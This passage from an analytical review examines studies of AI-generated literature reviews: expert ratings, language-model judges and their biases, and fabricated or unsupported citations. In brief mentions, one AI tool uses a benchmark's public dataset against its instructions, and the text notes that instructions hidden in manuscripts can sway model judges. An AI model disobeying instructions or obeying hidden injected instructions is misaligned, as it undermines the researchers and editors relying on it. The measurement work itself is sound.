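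| Anderson-Frey | NotebookLM | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.78 |

The two experts disagreed about how high to score the tools and how to rank them. Schultz's marks were 0.94 points higher on average, and he put Claude Code well ahead, at 4.32. Anderson-Frey gave the same text 2.82 and scored the three tools almost equally, with a different one first. Their marks were identical in 24% of cases and differed by at least two points in a third.

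Both reviewers did score every tool's text higher for accuracy than for insight. Anderson-Frey's gap was at least 1.1 points for each tool, and she called the texts "just a summary without any insights." Schultz's gap was 0.8 for NotebookLM and 0.5 for Codex, but only 0.1 for Claude Code, which is equivalent to one point on one of the ten themes. His mean insight score for Claude Code was 4.2, which hardly fits the paper's conclusion that both reviewers found little insight in the texts.

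The experts did not mark a human-written synthesis under the same conditions, so there is also no way to know what a good human author would have scored, or whether Anderson-Frey is simply a strict marker.

Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles in 7,480 words, including all 18 substantial ones. NotebookLM cited 41 (16 substantial) in 3,624 words, and Codex cited 27 (13 substantial) in 3,919 words. A random choice of 79 articles would include about 14 of the substantial ones, so Claude Code cited all 18 in large part because it cited so many articles. A random choice of 27 would include about five, compared with Codex's 13. This made Codex the most selective of the three, although it had been the worst at separating substantial articles from passing mentions in the database task. It also missed four of the six substantial articles published since 2020.

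### Errors that no reference check would catch

Schultz checked the direct quotations in the NotebookLM and Codex texts and in part of Claude Code's. Codex had none, and all those he checked in Claude Code's text were accurate. One of NotebookLM's two quotations had the wrong page number. NotebookLM attributed the other to a 2024 article on windstorms in France, but it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. NotebookLM is supposed to answer only from the uploaded files, but this sentence evidently came from somewhere else.

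Other errors took an expert to spot. One text used the abbreviation CIN for "capping inversion", the lid of warm air, when meteorologists use it for "convective inhibition", a measure of the energy that holds rising air back. Another described a warm conveyor belt (a stream of warm, rising air) as bringing in cooler air. Two tools invented or altered technical terms, such as "edge-of-lid escape" for the process in which moist air flows out from under the lid and sets off storms. None of the three tools accounted for the fact that air from Africa passes over Spain on its way north, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from.

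One text described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles describe it that way too, so a reader who followed the citation would find support for the claim. But the original 1968 definition has warm, dry air above a moist layer. Only someone who knew the history of the term would see that the synthesis had copied an error from the literature.

All three texts also overstated how far researchers agree. Schultz noted that the tools used unusually strong language on the theme of agreement in the literature, and NotebookLM's text included a claim of "absolute consensus". The prompt included an instruction not to call anything a consensus unless the sources showed it. That evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because asking about areas of agreement presupposes that there are some.

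The tools did better at proposing research. NotebookLM only repeated four gaps that authors had named, but Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked, such as a clear definition of the plume and calculations of the air's path across many events. Both made proposals close to the recommendations in the published review. The prompt helped them, since four of its ten themes reflected concerns from the review. All three tools also proposed work on subjects broader than the Spanish plume.

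### How far the results apply

The study covers one topic, and each tool ran once per task, so some differences between tools may be chance. Schultz marked texts on the subject of his own review, and some of the benchmark's classifications may be debatable. The review came out more than a year before the tests, so the underlying models may also have been trained on it. The team excluded a sixth search, by NotebookLM, because it had used the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to. That search also produced the study's only fabricated reference, which had the DOI of an unrelated paper.

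The tools may have received low marks for insight partly because the prompt was designed mainly to prevent errors. Its rules penalised unsupported statements, but none rewarded a well-argued interpretation. The tools could reason across articles if they labelled the result an inference, but the prompt didn't define that label, and both experts found the labels unclear. Al Kalbani and colleagues accept that the prompt may have limited the tools' insight, but they tried only one prompt for each task, so they can't say how much difference a better one would make.

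The tools ran on entry-level paid plans, which limit how much searching a deep-research tool can do. The models were recent, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two main ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, days before the searches (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and its successor on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol completes simulated computer tasks in about half the time and with higher scores. Such a model may search more thoroughly, but it will still need a login to read a subscription journal. It could well be better at judging what an article contributes, but checking that would require a new test.

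All the tools were general-purpose products. The test did not include OpenScholar, which did much better in its own comparison with human writers, or any system that organises a review around a citation network. Such a system might find more of the older articles, but a plain citation link wouldn't help it avoid the reading errors, because a passing mention and a detailed discussion can produce the same link.

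Al Kalbani and colleagues end with eight recommendations. They advise researchers to search with library access and check where websites blocked the tool, search publishers' sites and databases directly, and look separately for older work. They also advise researchers to judge each article's importance themselves, check claims and quotations against the sources, distrust a confident tone and have an expert review the result. The login test and the classification errors support most of this advice well. The eighth recommendation, to write more detailed prompts, has the least support, because the team compared no alternative prompts and acknowledged that the long list of rules in the synthesis prompt may have held the tools back.

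## Language models as judges in place of experts

Most papers on generated reviews rely mainly on LLM judges, which are language models that researchers prompt to grade a review in place of a person, because expert ratings are costly. In the Spanish plume study, two specialists gave 300 marks to three texts. Pedinotti and Santus needed more than a thousand marks to compare StructSurvey with a version of SurveyForge, since they scored 66 reviews on four criteria, using two language models as graders and two prompts for each. They accept that expert ratings would be stronger evidence, but consider them too costly for many long documents. Bao and colleagues limited their human evaluation to computer science for a similar reason.

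### How a judge scores a review

A judge's prompt contains much the same material as a human rater's instructions. In DeepSurvey-Bench, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the topic, the full text of the review, a definition of one criterion and a description of each mark from 1 to 5. For coverage, a 3 means the review is generally comprehensive but misses a few key points, and a 4 means it leaves out only very minor topics. The prompt doesn't list the topics a review should cover, so the judge has to rely on what the model learned in training and is unlikely to notice if a review omits an important but very recent paper.

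Researchers also have to decide how much text the judge scores at once and whether to include a human-written survey for comparison. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SurveyBench*, tried three set-ups on 20 computer-science topics. They tested AutoSurvey, SurveyForge, OpenAI's Deep Research and a system called LLM×MapReduce-V2. The average marks for content, out of 5, were:

| Set-up | Four systems | Human surveys |
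|---|---|---|
| Whole survey, no reference | 4.97–5.00 | 4.94 |
| One chapter at a time, no reference | 4.81–4.98 | 4.67 |
| Whole survey, with a human survey as reference | 4.03–4.42 | Fixed at 5 |

Without a reference, the model acting as judge gave almost everything full marks and ranked the human surveys last. The gap widened when it scored by chapter, mostly because it marked the human authors lower on fluency and coherence. A chapter by a human author may depend on definitions from earlier chapters, which would make it look less coherent on its own, but the study didn't test this.

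Sun and colleagues call the results without a reference inflated and prefer the third set-up, which uses one. But in that set-up, the human surveys score 5 only because the researchers fixed their mark at 5. No generated survey could score higher, so the gap between human and generated surveys is partly a result of that choice. The set-ups also rank the systems differently. Deep Research had the lowest content mark of the four systems in both set-ups without a reference, but the highest with one.

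The team also used quizzes, which give the judge a narrower task. A model writes questions and answers from paragraphs in human surveys. A program then finds the most relevant passages in the generated survey, and a model answers each question from those passages alone. The judge compares the answer with the original and scores it from 0 to 10, with an automatic 0 if the passages don't support it. SurveyForge's surveys averaged 1.5 points on these questions. They had scored 5.00 out of 5 for content when judged without a reference and 4.03 with one.

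A good survey with a different emphasis from the human one would also score badly on these quizzes, so 1.5 out of 10 probably understates SurveyForge's quality. But the specific questions revealed missing detail that the general marks did not reflect.

### Agreement with human raters

Researchers usually justify a judge by having people grade some of the same material. The teams behind SurveyG, DeepSurvey-Bench and SurveyAgent-HKA reported these results:

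| Study | What the judge and people graded | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyG | Content of 200 reviews | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.71 |
| SurveyG | Outlines of the same reviews | Kappa 0.70 | Kappa 0.75 |
| DeepSurvey-Bench | Seven criteria on 40 reviews | Kappa 0.85–0.86 | Kappa 0.82–0.85 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | Whether reviews covered 30 key points | 84% correct | Kappa 0.82 |
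| SurveyAgent-HKA | Similarity of 20 pairs of outlines, out of 5 | Average difference of 0.70 and 0.95 points | Not reported |

The 84% can't be compared directly with the kappas, which correct for chance. In computer science, SurveyAgent-HKA's reviews covered about half of the human surveys' key points. If the same was true of the 30 points in this test, chance agreement would be about 50%, and 84% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.68, below the two human annotators' 0.82. With only 30 points, the judge's true accuracy could be from about 66% to 93%.

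Some of the variation in the table comes from differences between the tasks. Whether a review covers a given point is a yes-or-no question that can be answered from the text. In the SurveyG study, however, GPT-4o and the experts gave marks out of 100 for broad qualities such as synthesis. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain how they grouped those marks to calculate kappa, which counts 84 and 85 as a disagreement unless they fall in the same category. The grouping could have changed the result considerably.

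The rubric probably matters too. The people and models in DeepSurvey-Bench used the same description of each mark, and some of these descriptions mention features that are easy to find, such as a stated research objective with an explanation of its background.

Kappa also depends on how much quality varies. In DeepSurvey-Bench, the human evaluators' average marks for the three systems they rated were all between 3.2 and 4.0, so most individual marks were probably 3 or 4. If the marks were split evenly between the two, a kappa of 0.85 would require identical marks in more than 92% of cases. The judges also agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. This could happen if the researchers compared each judge with the three evaluators' average, which varies less than one person's marks, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

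Finally, the raters differed in expertise. Nguyen and colleagues matched 20 doctoral students and research engineers to topics they knew. In DeepSurvey-Bench, the same three evaluators marked all 40 reviews, which covered a wide range of topics. Outside their specialism, they had to rely more on the text, which was all the judge had. Less specialised raters may therefore agree with a judge more, so the highest kappa in the table isn't necessarily the best evidence.

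### Agreement with real peer reviewers

SurveyReview is a harder test because its marks come from the reports of real peer reviewers, who didn't use the judge's rubric. The papers are surveys submitted for peer review, not reviews from the systems under study. As explained earlier, annotators turned the reviewers' comments into marks of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on four dimensions. Zhang and colleagues compared these with the judges' marks in two ways:

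$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |s_j - \hat{s}_j| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (s_j - \hat{s}_j)^2$$

Here *s*<sub>j</sub> is the reviewer's mark, *ŝ*<sub>j</sub> is the judge's and *m* is the number of marks. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two marks. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each distance before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. If a judge gives 1 when the reviewer gave −1, this adds 2 to the MAE sum and 4 to the MSE sum.

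The team also trained its own evaluator, SurveyAlign, by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-32B on the reviewers' marks and reasons. The table also includes two hypothetical judges, each of which gives every survey the same mark. Their errors are calculated from the distribution of marks in the whole dataset, where 66% are −1 and 25% are 1.

| Judge | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always −1 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
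| SurveyAlign | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.15 | 2.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.25 | 2.77 |
| Always 1 | 1.50 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 1.51 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.53 | 3.94 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on reviewers' marks greatly improves a judge. SurveyAlign's errors are much smaller than GPT-5.2's. However, they are about the same as those of a judge that always gives −1 without reading the survey. Before training, the model's errors were close to those of a judge that always gives 1. Training may therefore have taught it mainly that reviewers criticise more than they praise. The comparison is approximate because the marks in the test set may be distributed slightly differently.

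The judges' explanations support this reading. GPT-5.2 rated how well each judge's explanation matched the reviewer's, from 0 to 1. Training moved Qwen3-32B's marks closer to the reviewers', but its explanations scored 0.36 both before and after. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations scored highest, at 0.48, although its marks were further from the reviewers' than GPT-5.2's were.

One experiment used a citation network to help the judge assess coverage. A program collected papers that cite or are cited by the survey's references, then ranked them by their number of links to those references. It added the top papers to the prompt, up to twice the number of references. This reduced SurveyAlign's MAE for coverage only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56, but it addresses a real weakness by giving the judge some of the literature that a survey may have left out.

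No judge could reach zero error on this test, because two reviewers of the same paper often disagree. The study doesn't report how well one reviewer's marks predict another's, so it isn't clear how much of GPT-5.2's error a human would also make. GPT-5.2 was also a judge in DeepSurvey-Bench, where its average kappa with three human evaluators using the same rubric was 0.85. So the same model can agree closely with people who share its rubric and still differ from a typical peer reviewer by more than a point.

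### Preference for text written by models

The low marks for human surveys in SurveyBench could mean that judges prefer text written by models. In DeepSurvey-Bench, by contrast, the human surveys averaged at least 4.75 on every measure of content and outline quality, and no system averaged more than 4.67. Its human surveys had been selected for quality, and its judges were different models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Isolating a bias would require comparing human and generated surveys of equal quality, which neither study did.

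*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and peer reviews from three machine-learning conferences. The papers were research papers, not literature reviews, and most of the reviewers were people, some of whom had help from a model. The study used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a text as LLM-assisted if the share was above 15%.

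LLM-assisted reviews appeared to favour LLM-assisted papers because they were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and a larger share of the LLM-assisted papers were weak. In the first results, from the conference ICLR, human-written papers scored 0.25 points higher in LLM-assisted reviews than in other reviews, and LLM-assisted papers scored 0.63 points higher. The gap between these two increases remained after the team adjusted for subject area but disappeared when they controlled for the quality of the papers.

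The team also had models write complete reviews of papers without a human reviewer. The ratings in these reviews were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones, which resembles the near-perfect marks in SurveyBench. A judge that marks every literature review leniently can make a weak system look good, even if the judge doesn't prefer generated text.

Sharma and colleagues also cite experiments in which instructions hidden in a text changed a model's verdict. This matters for any journal or conference that screens submissions with a language model, because an author could put such instructions in the manuscript.

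### Preference for a model's own output

A language model used as a judge may also favour its own text or text from related models. This may have happened in Wu and colleagues' comparison of generated and published reviews, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have graded its own writing.

The SurveyG study contains a better test of whether judges favour reviews from their own model family, although the team ran it for another purpose. Nguyen and colleagues generated reviews with GPT-4o-mini and again with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had larger models from the same families, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade them. For SurveyForge, GPT-4o gave the Gemini versions slightly higher marks on all five criteria. The other differences followed no clear pattern, and none was larger than 1.3 points out of 100. This is some evidence against a strong family preference, but many of the marks were above 90, which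 left little room for one to appear.

Other studies did find a bias. Sharma and colleagues cite one in which models rated their own text higher than other text, and another in which assistants built on language models consistently preferred options that a model had presented. Neither study concerned peer review, but both give good reason not to let a model grade reviews it wrote.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the SurveyG marks, because that test compared only model-written reviews. A judge might treat reviews from two model families alike and still unfairly prefer a generated review to a published one written by people.

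### Length and severity

Experts in the OpenScholar study preferred longer answers, and language models used as judges may share that preference. The simplest test would be to give a judge the same review at two lengths, but none of these studies did so. In SurveyBench, Deep Research used the fewest tokens of the four systems. Its content marks were the highest of the four when the prompt included a human survey and the lowest when it didn't. This is consistent with a judge that rewards length when it has no human survey for comparison, but the systems also differed in many other ways.

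Some judges are stricter than others. In the SurveyG study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave AutoSurvey's reviews 46 out of 100 for critical analysis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 84, so a score means little without the name of the judge. The ranking was more stable, since all four judges put SurveyG first on this criterion. The kappa of 0.61 applies only to GPT-4o, because the team didn't measure how well the other three judges agreed with experts.

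Pedinotti and Santus tried to reduce such effects by averaging the marks of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 and by using two differently worded prompts for each criterion. Averaging reduces the influence of one model's harsh marking or one awkward phrase. It doesn't remove errors that both models make, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written all the prompts.

The choice of rubric can also change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues ranked 40 generated reviews with DeepSurvey-Bench and three other benchmarks. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of reviews, was between 0.36 and 0.45. If there were no ties, the benchmarks put 27% to 32% of the pairs in the opposite order.

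### Writing for the judge

A system can improve its scores by adapting to the judge's criteria. SurveyG's evaluation agent rates each draft on some of the qualities that the LLM judges later grade, such as synthesis and critical analysis. Part of the gain from revision may therefore come from phrases and headings that language models associate with good reviews.

DeepSurvey-Bench has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues had the original systems revise 40 low-scoring reviews using the judges' feedback, without changing the outline or the references. The same panel of judges then gave higher marks on all seven criteria. The researchers see this as evidence that the feedback is useful, and it may well be. But no person graded the revised versions, so the higher marks could mean that the reviews improved or only that they fit the rubric better.

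High marks also need a check against accuracy. The DeepSurvey-Bench evaluators examined 400 claims from 40 reviews with high marks and found that the cited sources directly supported 91% of them. This doesn't show that a judge's mark predicts accuracy, because the evaluators didn't examine any reviews with low marks, which might have done just as well.

### From average agreement to a single verdict

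A language model can agree well with experts over many reviews and still be unreliable on a single one. Suppose its mark for an outline differs from an expert's by 0.8 points out of 5 on average, which is between the two figures that Bao and colleagues reported. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel out over 20 outlines, and the average mark will be off by only about 0.18. But if the model gives one outline 3.5, an expert could easily give it less than 3 or more than 4.

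If the judge makes the same error on every review, such as adding half a point for fluent prose, averaging the scores doesn't remove it. A comparison between two systems can still be valid if both write equally fluently, but a comparison between a generated review and a plainly written human one isn't, because the judge favors the generated review for its fluency.

Suppose an editor has to accept or reject literature reviews, and half of them deserve to pass. With a kappa of 0.61, the judge and an expert would reach different decisions on about one review in five. Two experts with a kappa of 0.71 would differ on about one in seven. The judge looks nearly as good as a second expert on this measure, but experts can discuss their disagreements and check the sources.

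A language model that is accurate on average can still misjudge the cases that matter most. A city planner may want to know whether a review covers canopy shade. A judge with 84% accuracy would get about one such question in six wrong, and that figure doesn't show whether the errors are on obvious points or subtle ones. In the Spanish plume study, one generated text wrongly described the plume as moist because several published articles do. A judge trained on the same articles might well accept the mistake.

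### What a judge can and cannot replace

The evidence best supports using language models as judges to compare versions of one system over many topics. A developer may need hundreds of scores to decide whether a new search step helps, and experts can't reread every draft. The versions have a similar style, so many of the judge's biases affect them equally. Judges are also useful for narrow questions with answers in the text, such as whether a review mentions a given method.

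Language models are much less suitable for judging whether a generated review is as good as a human one. The SurveyBench scores depended heavily on whether the prompt included a reference, and experts in LitReview Arena preferred human drafts by a wide margin. A model also can't replace a specialist who knows which papers are missing or which definition is wrong, unless the researchers supply that knowledge in the prompt.

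Researchers can make a judge's marks more informative by having at least two experts grade each review in a random sample of the same reviews. They should then report how closely the experts agree with each other and how well a judge would score if it always gave the most common mark. Calculating that score needs no extra ratings, and in SurveyReview it changes the interpretation of the main result.

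## Checking references and claims

An expert's preference or a judge's mark doesn't show whether a particular sentence in a review is true. To find that out, someone has to follow the reference, which should pass four tests:

1. Existence: there is such a work.
2. Details: the title, authors, year, journal and identifier are right.
3. Support: the work bears out the claim.
4. Choice: it is the right work to cite, such as the study that made the finding and not a later paper that mentions it.

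*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It adds that an ordinary list of citations often establishes only that the sources exist, and not always reliably.

Suppose the city planner's review states that street trees reduce deaths in heat waves by 15%, and cites a paper on air temperature in one street. The planner finds the paper, and its authors, journal, year and DOI all match the reference. But the paper mentions deaths only in its introduction, where it reports that another team estimated a 15% reduction among people over 75 in one city. The paper doesn't support the review's claim, because the review has turned a result for one age group in one city into a general fact. If the planner corrects the wording, the paper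 will support the sentence, but the review should still cite the other team's paper instead, because only that paper shows how the team reached its estimate.

A program can do most of the checking of whether a reference exists and whether its details are correct. Checking whether the cited paper supports the claim requires opening it, and judging whether it was the right paper to cite requires knowing the field. The specialists on cross-education were judging the choice of paper when they complained that a generated review cited a secondary source instead of the original experiment.

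### Measurements on older models

The first studies asked models to give references from memory. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to invented titles.

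Chelli and colleagues (2024) gave three models the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews on shoulder injuries and compared the models' references with the studies in the reviews. The rate of hallucinated papers was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. The researchers counted a paper as hallucinated if two of the title, first author and year were wrong, so these rates could include real papers cited with the wrong author and year as well as invented ones.

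GPT-4 gave 119 references, of which 34 were hallucinated and 16 were in the original reviews. The other 69 were apparently real, but the human reviewers had not included them. Some may have been reasonable to cite, but the models had the reviewers' criteria, so most were probably the wrong papers. Poor selection was a bigger problem for GPT-4 than fabrication.

In *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2024) covered many more subjects. They took 1,105 reviews that Annual Reviews published in 2023 and gave five models three tasks, all without search: list ten references on the topic, write an abstract, and write a review of about 1,000 words with ten references. A program looked up each reference in Semantic Scholar. It accepted a reference if the title and at least one other detail matched, or if the title was wrong but three other details were right.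 This mainly tests whether a reference exists, since one could pass with the wrong journal, volume and pages.

| Model | Real references in the list | Real references in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 12% | 29% |

The fifth model, the much smaller Llama 3.2, reached only 5% in its reviews. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing the text and the references together makes the references more accurate. However, for the review task the models also received the abstract of the human review, which they didn't have when they listed references. This could explain some or all of the gain.

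In the list task, nearly all the models did best in mathematics and worst in chemistry, where Claude scored 62% and 44% respectively. Its correct references in mathematics averaged almost 2,000 citations each, so the models may have recalled famous papers best. The program agreed with human annotators on 86 of 100 references. Its mistakes, and gaps in Semantic Scholar, make the exact percentages uncertain but can't explain differences as large as those between Claude and Qwen.

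The result of an automatic check can depend heavily on the checker. Tang and colleagues measured whether each generated abstract was consistent with the human-written one. GPT-4o passed between 92% and 97% of the abstracts, depending on the model that wrote them, while a smaller program built for this purpose passed between 62% and 79%. These results don't bear on any of the four tests, because both checkers compared the abstracts with human-written ones rather than with cited sources. The generated reviews covered at most 62% of the key points in the human reviews, with no clear differences between disciplines for the four larger models.

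In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 medical questions. They then used a program to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources for whether the source supported the statement. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. GPT-4o with web search did better, but its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

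The last two figures imply that the errors clustered. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. So checking five claims from the same paragraph may mislead a reader about the whole text.

### Models from 2026 without search

Newer models still fabricate references when they write from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Across all 26 models, released between 2023 and 2026, 55% of responses were fabricated. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35% of their responses, and only 32% of their responses were correct in every detail the team checked.

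The task was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that fitted. Models could also decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the time, which helped give it the lowest fabrication rate, 10% of all responses. Of the references it did give, 21% were fabricated.

The study distinguishes unusually well between whether a cited paper exists and whether its details are correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time. Opus listed the authors correctly in 79% of those references and Sonnet in only 29%. The usual mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, so someone who checks only the first author and the year will miss it.

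Training models to use search may have led them to fabricate more references when search is turned off. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models from 2025 with their successors on research-level mathematics, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, so each response contained more fabricated references, even where the share of fabricated references had not risen. This may be because training rewarded the models for citing what they had found, and they keep producing references when they cannot search.

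### Models with search

| Study | Systems | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, search available | 7% fabricated | Existence |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, search available | 49% right in every detail | Details |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents | 3–13% of links probably never existed | Existence |
| Jeong | Biomedical agents | 0.7% of identifiers led nowhere | Existence |
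| Jeong | Biomedical agents | 11–16% of the rest didn't support the claim | Support |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven proprietary models | Source supported 39–77% of claims | Support |

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgery in February and March 2026. They collected 2,736 references and compared each with its record in PubMed. Every reference was fully correct in only 8% of the answers. Their standard was strict, since a single typing error counted against a reference, and they classed works missing from PubMed as fabricated. They also didn't record when ChatGPT searched. But they didn't test whether the references supported the claims, so they call 49% an upper limit on how reliable the citations are.

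Links to web pages fail in a similar way. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 5% to 18% of links did not work. They assumed that a dead page had never existed if the Internet Archive had no copy of it, which gave the 3% to 13% in the table. These figures may be a little high because the archive lacks some real pages. The two deep-research agents had a higher combined rate than the ordinary search models because of Google's agent, which had a rate of 13%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. The ten systems date from 2025 or earlier.

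Agents with access to good databases rarely cite papers that don't exist. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents access to PubMed and nine other biomedical sources and had them work on unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations had an identifier that led nowhere. But a model used as a judge rated 15.9% of the working citations as not supporting the claim, and the rate was 10.6% with a judge from another model family. In one case, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly right, and named the correct trial, but the PubMed number it gave belonged to a study of eye disease. Checking only whether the number worked would have missed this error.

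*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores for how often cited pages support the claims. It tested 14 models as research agents on general questions. For the eleven proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported only 39% of the claims for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the group.

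The method may explain part of the gap between these figures and Jeong's. The program checked each source separately, so it would mark a claim as unsupported if the claim needed two sources together. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the model may not have meant to cite. In another experiment, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Longer reports with more uncited sentences could also explain some of the decline, but are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's 62-point fall.

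None of these studies measured choice or used full literature reviews, and the models they tested now have successors. The figures are still enough to guide checking. When a model can search, a reader is now more likely to find a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it than a paper that doesn't exist.

### How far programs and reviewers catch the errors

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and looks them up in the Internet Archive, and let the models correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links because of paywalls and blocks on automated requests. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it ran the check and then proposed the same bad links again.

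Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate than checking whether it is relevant. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models as citation checkers. The best F1 score was 0.91 for relevance and 0.75 for support. The best model on support had a kappa of 0.70 against the correct labels, and the differences between the eight models were within the margin of error. The test was deliberately difficult, with only 18% of the claims supported, so a checker might do better on an ordinary review. A model can usefully sort claims into likely supported and likely unsupported, but someone still has to read a sample of both.

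A citation also doesn't show that the model used the source. Al Kalbani, McGuire and colleagues, who checked every quotation in their Spanish plume database against the articles, cite work by van Dort and Heuss on the internals of a model that writes from retrieved passages. Whether that model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Some systems, such as OpenScholar, also add missing citations after the text is written.

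Peer review doesn't reliably catch even fabricated references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero used its detection software on submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found 50 with at least one fabricated reference that reviewers had not flagged. It later found more than 100 fabricated references in published papers from another conference, NeurIPS. GPTZero sells detection software, but anyone can check whether a reference is fabricated by searching for the cited paper.

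### The checks in the propane system

The system that wrote the review of propane dehydrogenation has more internal checks than most. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Review Generation Method Based on Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the propane paper by a different team from the one behind the medical study, describe five:

1. A program discards any output that breaks a fixed format, since invented content often comes with broken formatting.
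2. A program compares every DOI in the output with the DOIs of the collected papers.
3. The language model judges whether each extracted answer is relevant to its question, and the system drops those that aren't.
4. The system puts every question to each paper five times and combines the answers, on the assumption that random errors won't recur.
5. Each conclusion carries a DOI, so that a reader can trace it.

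The system had to generate 875 paragraphs to get 315 that passed the first two checks. The DOI check ensures that cited papers exist, because references can only come from the collection. It can't detect a real DOI attached to the wrong claim.

Repetition helps check whether sources support the claims, but it catches only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In a separate stage, the system extracted catalyst properties such as composition and performance from the papers. A single attempt was right 79% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority of five attempts would be right 93.5% of the time. The combined answers were right 93.7% of the time, which is good evidence that most errors were random. About 6% of the combined values were still wrong, typically because a correct number had the wrong unit or definition.

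### What 600 clean checks can prove

The paper's best-known figure is a risk of invented content below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Suppose that a share *p* of all answers contains an error. The chance of checking *n* independent answers and finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out an error rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

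For *p* = 0.005, 598 clean checks are needed. As an approximation, *n* clean checks rule out error rates above 3/*n*.

A doctoral student found no invented content in 875 answers. The published upper limit of 0.485% on the rate of invented content is based only on the 788 cases with nothing to extract. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives exactly this figure for 788 cases with no inventions. The limit is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the system reports a finding that is there.

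The checks also weren't independent. All 875 came from 25 papers, with 35 questions on each. If the system misunderstands a paper, several of its answers about that paper are likely to be wrong. In the extreme case, where a paper's answers are either all sound or all faulty, the sample amounts to 25 checks without an error and rules out only error rates above about 11%. The correct upper limit is probably between that figure and the one for 875 independent checks.

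The limit also depends on what counts as an error. Wu and colleagues counted content that was invented or that deviated from the paper. They counted omissions separately and were "relatively tolerant" of them. The limit applies only to the answers extracted from papers, not to the extracted catalyst data, where errors were common, or to the sentences of the finished review, where the model combined answers from several papers. Researchers also traced claims in the finished review, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many, so that check doesn't provide a limit.

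### A sample for one review

Few readers can make 600 checks, but a reader with one generated review can learn a good deal from about 30 well-chosen ones. Suppose the planner's review has 80 references and 200 claims with citations.

1. Look up all 80 references, by DOI and by title, and compare the full list of authors as well as the year and journal. A fabricated reference is a reason to check every claim in that section, since the model may have written it from memory.
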